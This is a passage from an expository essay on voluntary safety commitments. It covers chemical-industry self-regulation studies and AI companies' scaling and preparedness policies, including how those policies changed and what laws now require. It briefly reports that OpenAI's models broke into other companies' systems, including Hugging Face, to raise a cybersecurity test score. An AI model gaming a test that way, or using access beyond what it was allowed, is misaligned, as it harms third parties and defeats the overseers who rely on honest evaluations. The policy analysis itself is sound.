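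To separate the effect of Responsible Care from differences between the companies that joined and those that didn't, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant in question. For example, local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey gives its owner more reason to join. If the owner joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, although nothing has changed there. If the programme works, the Louisiana plant should become cleaner than similar plants whose owners had no such reason to join. The study found no average reduction in pollution between 1988 and 2001. Some of its estimates suggested that members' plants became dirtier relative to similar plants, by 7 to 9 per cent in an early draft and by about 16 per cent in the final version.

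The same two economists found a much more favourable result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimated fall was only 0.66 per 100 plants.

The larger estimate deserves some caution. According to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides for *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, members had more accidents than non-members, 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12. The larger estimate depends on a calculation that members would have had 4.31 if they had not joined, nearly four times the non-members' rate. That is possible, since riskier firms tended to join, but the result was only weakly significant. The smaller estimate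 seems safer to rely on, and a reduction of that size would still be a real benefit.

They also offer a plausible reason why members might have prevented accidents but not pollution. An accident is expensive for the company that has it, and managers can prevent many accidents by being more attentive. Reducing pollution often requires new equipment and saves the company little. If this is right, Responsible Care mainly helped companies do what was already in their interest.

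From 2005 the association required every member to have an outside certifier check its management. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents in a sample of 1,136 plants. Because accidents are rare, the 2018 study could have missed a modest benefit, but it should have detected a large one.

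The industry did benefit from the programme. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one chemical company's accident did less harm to other companies after Responsible Care began. King and Lenox had described the industry's reputation as a shared resource that any careless member could damage for the rest. Responsible Care seems to have done more to protect that reputation than to reduce air pollution.

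The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 per cent since 2017, and that third parties audit nearly 1,200 of their plants. Without figures for similar non-members, nobody can tell how much of that cut the programme caused.

### Why weak members join

A company with a poor safety record has more to gain from joining a respected industry safety code than a company with a good record, because after an accident it can tell a court or a journalist that it was following accepted practice. To illustrate how this affects who joins, suppose membership is worth $3 million a year to the company with the poor record and $1 million to the one with the good record. Fully complying with the code would cost the first company $5 million and the second $500,000.

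If nobody checks, the dirty company can join, ignore the code and gain $3 million. If an auditor is sure to catch violations and the association expels violators, the dirty company would have to spend $5 million to keep a membership worth $3 million, so it stays out. In either case, the clean company gains $500,000 by joining and complying. An audit without the threat of expulsion would not change the dirty company's decision unless the findings became public.

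Some evidence supports this reasoning. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) describes a comparison of four trade association programmes covering more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles and paper. Dirtier firms tended to join at least one programme, and cleaner firms tended to join another. The programmes that did not attract polluters had a history of expelling non-compliant members. Four programmes are too few to prove that expulsion kept polluters from joining.

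The chemical distributors' association had one of the stricter programmes. Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice* (2002), reports that it expelled three companies in 1995 for refusing an outside review of their policies, and later nine more for refusing on-site inspections. The distributors had a commercial reason to be strict. Chemical manufacturers were already inspecting them one by one and could take their business elsewhere, so a single inspection that every manufacturer trusted would save trouble. But the association kept the expelled companies' names secret, which must have softened the penalty.

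Nash's account also suggests why certification may have achieved so little in Responsible Care. When the manufacturers' association first offered outside reviews in 1994, reviewers checked, for example, whether a company had a plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan worked. The company owned the report and decided who could see it. If the compulsory reviews after 2005 were similar, a company could have passed without changing much at its plants.

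An expelled company goes on making chemicals, so a programme could expel every polluter and have an excellent record without making the air any cleaner. Changing what a company does requires somebody who can withhold something it needs. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear companies inspect one another's plants. The institute twice gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees considers the institute highly successful. It also had fewer companies to manage than Responsible Care, and regulation limited competition between them.

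King concludes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective self-regulation programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of a law, and that the more successful ones often use outside checks. The certification studies suggest that outside checks are not enough by themselves.

### Other voluntary programmes

Reviews of voluntary environmental programmes other than Responsible Care are not much more encouraging. The OECD's *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy* (2003) concluded that such programmes' environmental effectiveness was "often questionable" and their economic efficiency "generally low". *The Effectiveness of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, Morgenstern and Pizer's summary of their 2007 book on seven programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan, concludes that governments need mandatory rules to achieve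 deep cuts in pollution.

Resources for the Future's *The Performance of Voluntary Climate Programs* describes a study of two American programmes. Climate Wise asked companies to promise emissions reductions, while 1605(b) let them report reductions to a public register. Morgenstern, Pizer and Jhih-Shyang Shih used spending on fuel and electricity as a stand-in for emissions, and allowed for differences between the firms that joined and those that did not. They estimated that the programmes' effect on this spending was no more than 10 per cent and probably less than 5.

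The wording of safety promises may partly explain their disappointing record. Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008) reports that Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides pooled nine earlier studies and found that voluntary programmes fell short of expectations. Darnall suggested that companies outside a programme may set themselves harder goals than its members have to meet, and that specific, challenging goals produce better results. The American government's 33/50 Program at least had a clear target, asking companies to cut certain emissions by 33 per cent in 1992 and 50 per cent in 1995. Outsiders could check whether a company had met that target, but they could not check whether it had met the Responsible Care codes.

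These results fall between the two extremes that famous cases suggest. Companies usually give voluntary promises some weight, but the promises seem to change their behaviour by only a few per cent.

### Technologies that people held back

The research group AI Impacts deliberately looked for the opposite kind of case, valuable technologies that people had declined to pursue or had pursued slowly. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or treatment. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws lessons from the three cases.

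The potential benefits were large. Korzekwa estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. Challenge trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. Researchers had run at least 60 such trials for other diseases between 1970 and 2018, but nobody ran one for COVID-19 until regulators had approved several vaccines on the basis of ordinary trials.

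Korzekwa thinks social norms accounted for much of the restraint, especially where enforceable rules backed them up. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of regulators would be fined and would also lose its standing in medicine. Regulators also have an incentive to be cautious, because people blame them for approving something harmful but seldom for blocking something useful. Scientists have particular influence early in a technology's development. In 2006 Paul Crutzen broke the taboo on discussing geoengineering, and within two years the number of papers on the subject had risen more than twentyfold.

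Restraint can also reinforce itself. Engineers learn to build a technology more cheaply and safely by building it, so limits on its use slow its improvement, which gives people less reason to use it. In geoengineering, opponents cite the lack of safety evidence as a reason to stop the small experiments that could provide some.

These cases show that people can forgo a great deal of value for decades, but not how often they do. Heninger chose them because restraint had occurred, just as a historian of disasters chooses cases where restraint failed. To estimate how often restraint works, a researcher would have to list tempting technologies without knowing the outcomes, then count how many were held back.

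It is also unclear how tempted anyone was, as Korzekwa admits. A cooler planet might be worth trillions to humanity, but no company could charge everyone who benefited. Korzekwa calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation, and calls some of the conclusions very speculative. Some of the figures are also disputable. Korzekwa says safety oversight made American nuclear plants ten times as expensive to build, but Eash-Gates and colleagues found that safety rules explained only part of the rise in the cost of containment buildings.

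### Harm that may come only once

All the studies with comparison groups measured things that happen often. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied 304 accidents, each of which killed at least one person or put three in hospital. None of the studies could show whether Responsible Care made another disaster like Bhopal less likely.

As in the cavern example, a clean record would be weak evidence about a rare disaster. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's data covered about 7,900 *plant-years* for members, a plant-year being one plant operating for one year. If a plant would normally have a disaster once in 20,000 years, members together had a 67 per cent chance of having none in that time even if the programme did nothing, and an 82 per cent chance if it halved the risk.

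Researchers could use smaller harms as a guide to larger ones, but the results of Responsible Care are a reason to be careful. Members seem to have had fewer accidents because of the programme, but their pollution did not improve, so a good record on one hazard was a poor guide to another. The findings about incentives probably apply better to larger harms, because a company decides whether to join a programme, and how much to spend on complying, before anyone knows whether there will be a disaster.

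Average behaviour also matters less if a single failure can harm everyone. If members of a programme cut their emissions by 5 per cent on average, the air is cleaner even if some of them cheat. But suppose ten companies could each cause a global disaster, and each has a 95 per cent chance of keeping the promise that would prevent it. If their chances are independent, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will break its promise. Korzekwa makes a similar point about AI. Two nuclear plants produce about twice as much waste as one, but a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, norms and rules that worked as well as those for nuclear power would not be good enough.

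## What has happened to the safety conditions AI companies set for themselves?

AI companies have mostly written their own safety conditions. Nobody needed a licence to release a chatbot or, before that, to open a social network. But several leading companies promised, before any disaster or lawsuit, to hold back a model that became too dangerous.

These promises are usually *if-then commitments*: if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company must have certain safeguards before it goes further. The best-known set is the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

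### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, with advice from ARC Evals, an AI testing group now called METR. The policy covered only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic loosely modelled its "AI Safety Levels" on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, meaning that the model showed early signs of dangerous abilities but none reliable enough to cause a catastrophe. ASL-3 would apply to a model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or that showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

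Before training an ASL-3 model further, Anthropic had to protect its *weights*, the learned numbers that make up a model, well enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal them. It could release the model only if experts tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it. Anthropic promised to pause if the safeguards were not ready, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to. The financial planning was a sensible answer to time inconsistency because it made the promise to pause easier to keep.

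Testing takes time, so Anthropic built in a margin. It measured progress in *effective compute*, the computing power that goes into training, adjusted for better methods. It would test after every fourfold increase, and aimed to set the tests to give warning at a sixth of the dangerous level. A model that narrowly escaped a warning could then grow fourfold before the next test and still be at only about two-thirds of that level:

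4 × 1/6 = 2/3

The trigger was therefore fairly precise. But Anthropic was its own judge, and the only sanction was damage to its reputation.

### How the wording changed

Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing towards a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In a footnote, Anthropic said that other companies' dangerous models did not justify accepting the same risk from its own, because that reasoning could start a "race to the bottom".

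A year later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) had a much wider escape clause, also in a footnote. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The opening summary still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened with the same words.

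Anthropic removed them in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

| Version | On pausing | On rivals |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | "commit to pause the scaling" of models, or delay their release, if safeguards fall behind | Their dangerous models do "not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose the same risk |
| October 2024 | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | If they lack equivalent safeguards, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" |
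| February 2026 | Delay only in two situations that depend on rivals | On safety measures for the whole industry, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
| April 2026 | In other situations, "would strongly consider pausing" | As in February |

### The condition comes due

In May 2025 Anthropic could not tell whether its newest model, Claude Opus 4, had passed the threshold for helping people make biological or chemical weapons. The 2024 policy required the company to treat a model as having passed unless it could show otherwise. California's nuclear law assigns the burden of proof in the same way. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards when it released the model on 22 May. They included *classifiers*, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material.

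This was a real burden accepted on uncertain evidence, but Anthropic had made the standard easier to meet eight days earlier. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the security standard would no longer cover sophisticated insiders or employees working for a foreign state. Until then, it had excluded only the most sophisticated state-recruited insiders. Anthropic argued that would-be weapon makers were more likely to trick the model into helping them than to steal it. That argument concerns the hazard and may well be right, but nobody outside the company could easily check whether its security would have met the earlier standard.

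In March 2025 Anthropic had also dropped a promise to define its tests for ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model, saying that dangerous abilities do not fall neatly into levels. In the same update it added a threshold for a model's ability to help state weapons programmes, partly fulfilling the promise.

### Why Anthropic gave up the pause

Anthropic's main argument for version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was that AI companies face a collective action problem. If one company paused while its rivals carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

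Suppose, to use invented figures, that five companies each run an independent 2 per cent risk of causing a global catastrophe. The total risk is about 9.6 per cent. If one company stops, the total falls only to about 7.8 per cent, and it might not fall at all if the others speed up to take its customers. Each company can truthfully say that stopping alone would achieve little, even though the risk would disappear if all five stopped.

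Anthropic (2026) also said that its thresholds had proved unclear. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had meanwhile moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness than safety. A company acting alone also seemed unable to put some of the strongest safeguards in place. A report by the research organisation RAND described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

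Only the unclear thresholds have much to do with how dangerous the models are, and they do not justify a weaker condition, because Anthropic had decided in 2024 that it should add safeguards if it could not rule out a danger. The slow pace of government and the difficulty of stopping state hackers explain why the promise had become harder to keep, but they do not show that it was unnecessary.

Version 3.0 kept the existing safeguards and added new duties. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering some models that it uses only internally. It must also publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not binding. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with riskier rivals, the report must be approved by its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in governing the company.

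Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model if it has a clear lead, or if every close rival can make a strong case that its own models are safe and Anthropic cannot yet match them. It has made no firm promise for when a careless rival is close behind, which is when it would be most tempted to skip a pause. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

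### Was it a broken promise?

Williams and Freund at first reacted badly to the change but became more positive. They thought Anthropic was unlikely to have paused anyway, and preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. Keeping the promise and using its escape clause would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. They valued the Risk Reports, but said that Anthropic would still be "grading its own homework". They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker promise without the new reports, and thought Anthropic should push harder for regulation if it believed its own argument.

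Critics reportedly complain that Anthropic let people believe the pause was binding. The early documents support them. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming British government policy, Anthropic called the pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of a policy it was "unilaterally adopting". The company knew in 2023 that rivals might be reckless, and said that this would not excuse Anthropic.

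The promise had been conditional on rivals since October 2024, as Anthropic can reply, but the condition was in a footnote, which is poor notice when the opening summary contained a stronger promise. The promise had also been useful to the company. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice. Anthropic announced the change openly and explained it, which is more than Facebook did when it removed its explanation of data sharing. Anthropic still broke its promise in the ordinary sense, although it had never reached the point at which it had to pause.

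Anthropic has since narrowed its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Under the April version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one way to cross the threshold was for AI to double the rate of progress Anthropic would expect without it. In July Anthropic decided that this would not count if the overall pace was constant or slowing, because there would then be less reason to expect runaway acceleration. The argument is reasonable, but the change makes the threshold harder to reach. Two months later Amodei wrote that progress had become drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. If he is right, AI may be close to crossing even the narrower threshold.

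Other changes made the policy stricter. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers.

### Attempts to slow down together

Anthropic's argument about rivals implies that companies should pause together. In June 2026 it suggested "a global coordination mechanism" to slow or even pause AI development, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The company cited treaties on nuclear missiles as a loose model and said the leading laboratories would have to take part and prove they had slowed. Fudan University summarized the proposal as a call for laboratories in several countries to stop at the same time, because one stopping alone would accomplish much less. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the call was genuine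 and thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

That summer OpenAI's models broke into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees of several companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked governments to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to *How to pace the US frontier* by the forecasting group AI Futures Project.

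In early September, Fortune (2026) reported further temporary slowdowns. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called them a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". He also thought companies still seemed to lack serious preventive controls. His objection also applies to OpenAI's pause, which followed an accident, because no published rule determined when it should start or end.

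Later that month, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that companies give outside evaluators access like an employee's, that democratic governments and companies agree on limits, and that the United States seek an agreement with rival powers. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and by November it had begun working with such evaluators. This could remedy the policy's most obvious weakness, since outsiders would check whether the company kept its promises.

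Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, but the political communication scholar Dave Karpf did not think the industry should police itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead can gain from a slowdown that keeps its rivals behind. That is a reason to want someone else to set the pace, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

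On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted better protection for its weights and better alignment, meaning models that reliably behave as intended. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to alignment and other projects. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026).

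*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Anthropic may well lose a good part of its lead because of the delay, but the industry as a whole will slow down much less if its rivals carry on as before.

The delay weakens the claim that Anthropic would never slow down alone. It doesn't restore the old condition, because the current policy didn't require a delay. When Amodei announced the delay, he gave a minimum length and two general aims, but no test that outsiders could use to judge whether Anthropic had achieved those aims.

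Amodei also wrote that he believed AI could be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The condition for stopping is therefore a change in the company's own belief. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, and hardly argues for it. Unless others know what evidence would change Amodei's mind, they can't tell whether the condition has been met.

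### OpenAI's charter and framework

OpenAI made an even more demanding promise in its charter of April 2018. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI defined AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and feared that the last stage of building it would become a race with no time for safety. It wrote that a typical trigger for the promise might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

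OpenAI does not appear to have declared that any rival meets this description. To do so, it would have to decide that another company was close to AGI, careful enough and ahead of it, and it would then have to give up its business. Rivals have been close behind or ahead of OpenAI for some time, so the question is now a practical one. But the charter left OpenAI to judge whether each condition was met, so it can always avoid the commitment by deciding that a competitor is not careful enough.

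OpenAI has also changed how it describes its mission. In its tax return for 2023, the company said it aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its return for 2024, the mission was to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", with no mention of safety or financial return. The 2018 charter had already stated the mission in almost the same words as the later return and put safety in a separate section, so the change is weaker evidence that OpenAI abandoned safety than some critics claimed. A mission statement also doesn't specify when it requires action or who decides whether it has been met, so nobody could have enforced the word "safely".

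The Preparedness Framework is closer to Anthropic's policy. In the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the model's ability to act on its own. It would release a model only if the risk was medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and would stop developing one whose risk remained critical.

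In April 2025 OpenAI simplified the framework to two levels, High and Critical. It stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and said it would deal with political misuse through its rules for users. It also added a clause saying it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, say publicly what it was doing, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic had given itself a similar exception six months earlier, with somewhat fewer conditions.

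OpenAI's framework also had an effect. In July 2025 the company treated its ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on the web, as having High capability in biology, although it lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. It activated the corresponding safeguards before release, as Anthropic had done two months earlier.

OpenAI did worse with a promise about computing power. In July 2023 it said it would devote a fifth of what it had secured by then to research on controlling AI far more capable than people. Ten months later it dissolved the team responsible, and several people told Fortune in 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that share. OpenAI could say it still had time because the promise covered four years, but it had closed the project the computing power was for.

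### Google, Meta and xAI

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Musk's xAI, promised to publish safety frameworks. They also agreed that in an extreme case they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy is hard to reconcile with the second commitment, which made no exception for cases where competitors act recklessly.

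Google published a framework that month. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without the safety report that companies had promised to publish for significant new models. Google said the release was "experimental" and published a short report about three weeks later, when millions of people could already use the model. Similarly, the hydrogen company in the opening example could avoid its safety test by calling its cavern a pilot.

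Meta published its framework in February 2025 and said it would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it could not reduce. It has not announced such a case. xAI published a draft the same month and promised a final version within three months. It missed the deadline and released its Grok 4 model in July, before publishing the final framework in August.

### Scoring the White House promises

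The broadest comparison of AI companies' promises covers an earlier set, the eight commitments that seven companies made to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple did in 2024. They promised, among other things, to let outsiders test their models, protect unreleased weights, label AI-generated content and report their models' limitations.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025) turned these promises into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed. The average was 52 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero on this, so the other five must have averaged about 54 per cent.

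A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that met their criteria. The scores are better evidence of how little outsiders can verify than of how often companies break their commitments. A company could guard its model weights well but say nothing about it, partly because details might help a thief, or it could publish an impressive description of its security and not follow it. The commitments were also vague, and some barely applied to companies that mainly build products on other companies' models.

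Wang and colleagues also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because they had no comparison group like the one King and Lenox used for the chemical industry. A company that tests its models might have done so without the commitments, to avoid embarrassment.

### The same five outcomes for every company

| Company | Condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Stronger safeguards for a model that might help make weapons | *Honoured* in 2025, after Anthropic narrowed the security standard |
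| Anthropic | A pause if safeguards fall behind | *Dropped* in 2026, before it came due |
| OpenAI | Stronger safeguards for a model that might be High in biology | *Honoured* in 2025, with OpenAI as judge |
| OpenAI | Limits on a model's power to persuade | *Dropped* from the framework in 2025 |
| OpenAI | Help for a safer rival close to AGI | *Untested* |
| Google | A safety report with each significant new model | *Redefined* for Gemini 2.5 Pro, by calling the release experimental |
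| Meta | An end to work on a model with a critical risk it cannot reduce | *Untested* |
| xAI | A final framework by May 2025 | Closest to *honoured*, but three months late |

Few cases fit *revised on evidence* well. The best may be Anthropic's decision in 2024 that early signs of a model copying itself should no longer automatically trigger ASL-3 safeguards, and should instead lead to more tests and faster preparation. Anthropic had concluded that these abilities were less dangerous at that level than it first thought. This was a judgement about the hazard, but Anthropic was judging its own product. NIH's critics made the same objection about biologists judging their own work, though NIH at least put its proposals to public hearings.

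The companies honoured conditions that let them release a model with extra safeguards, but the conditions that might have stopped a model altogether either have not been tested or no longer exist. The sample is small, and a company that cancelled a dangerous project might never disclose it.

### What the law now requires

California was the first American state to require such frameworks by law. Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, the largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for companies of this size. A developer may change its framework, even to weaken it, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

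It also gives companies a reason to promise less, as Britain's Online Safety Act does for age checks. Anthropic now keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, so its more ambitious goals can stay voluntary.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. It takes effect in January 2027 and will require developers to have similar frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated a version closer to California's law, without that ban.

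Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice. The code allows them to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

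Europe therefore still has a form of the condition that Anthropic dropped from its own policy. A regulator can enforce it, and there is no general exception for a company whose rivals are careless. Companies still define what counts as acceptable, though the Commission can challenge them. Some members of Congress have proposed requiring developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model, but none of these laws does so.

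## When does it make sense to support advanced AI on conditions?

Whether outsiders should support advanced AI on conditions depends on how much the conditions would reduce the danger and how likely the developer is to keep them. Outsiders can also decide in advance what to do if the developer breaks its promises. Governments can refuse a licence, investors can withhold money, researchers can turn down a job, and voters can choose candidates who want stricter rules.

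### Four positions

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has long defended building AI while careful companies manage the risk. In his November essay, he argues that the danger depends on how people build and govern AI, so building it is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. In September he called Anthropic's approach a "middle way", arguing that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless. He wanted companies to compete on safety. A supporter who agrees can back the most careful company without waiting for a law.

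Amodei now wants laws as well. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic asked only for laws requiring companies to disclose their safety procedures and tests, because nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take. He changed his mind after Anthropic's Mythos Preview model showed that AI could threaten banks and critical infrastructure through cyberattacks. He would regulate the largest models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Outside testers would check them for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a model's release.

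Some politicians would also make support depend on binding rules, but they trust the companies less. Schiff (2026) argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress failed when it left social media companies to regulate themselves. Representative Sara Jacobs wants a law under which safety "never depends on a company's promise", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

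A third group would prohibit the most powerful systems until developers meet stated conditions. Its best-known text is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025.

Others reject conditions because they cause delay. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described President Trump in September as still opposed to regulation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* mentions the common worry that burdensome rules could slow innovation or make the United States less competitive. People can die because of delay. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and if AI speeds up medicine, each month of delay will leave some families in that position.

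Few American politicians now oppose all rules on AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. The Trump administration has also become more willing to regulate AI. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), by December 2026 the administration was in effect already approving advanced models before release, and a White House task force had given developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

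### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the risks of AI, organised the Statement. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public firmly supports building it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists among the signatories the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

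Not all of the Statement's signatories are conditional supporters. Bengio wants scientists to work out how to design systems that cannot harm people, so that humanity can advance safely towards superintelligence. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls superintelligent machines immoral and "completely unnecessary", and a safety finding seems unlikely to change his mind. Both could sign because the Statement does not commit anyone to supporting superintelligence once the conditions are met. Senator Bernie Sanders has gone further. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes his bill for a permanent ban, which would apply even if there were evidence that superintelligence was safe.

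The Statement is clear about what developers must achieve but not about when the prohibition begins to apply. Hardin defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. The Statement's introduction, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, refers to systems that significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. A company could build a system that meets the first definition and argue that it does not meet the second.

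It also doesn't specify who would decide whether there is a consensus. Neither did the 2015 gene-editing summit when it asked for "broad societal consensus". American courts had more success with a similar test, which judges enforced. In the 1920s a federal court ruled that scientific evidence was inadmissible unless scientists generally accepted the method behind it. This helped to keep lie detectors out of courtrooms, according to Issues in Science and Technology. But employers did not have to satisfy a judge, and by the early 1980s they and other organisations outside the federal government were giving more than a million lie detector tests a year to screen people for jobs. A consensus test for superintelligence would also need someone with the power to refuse permission.

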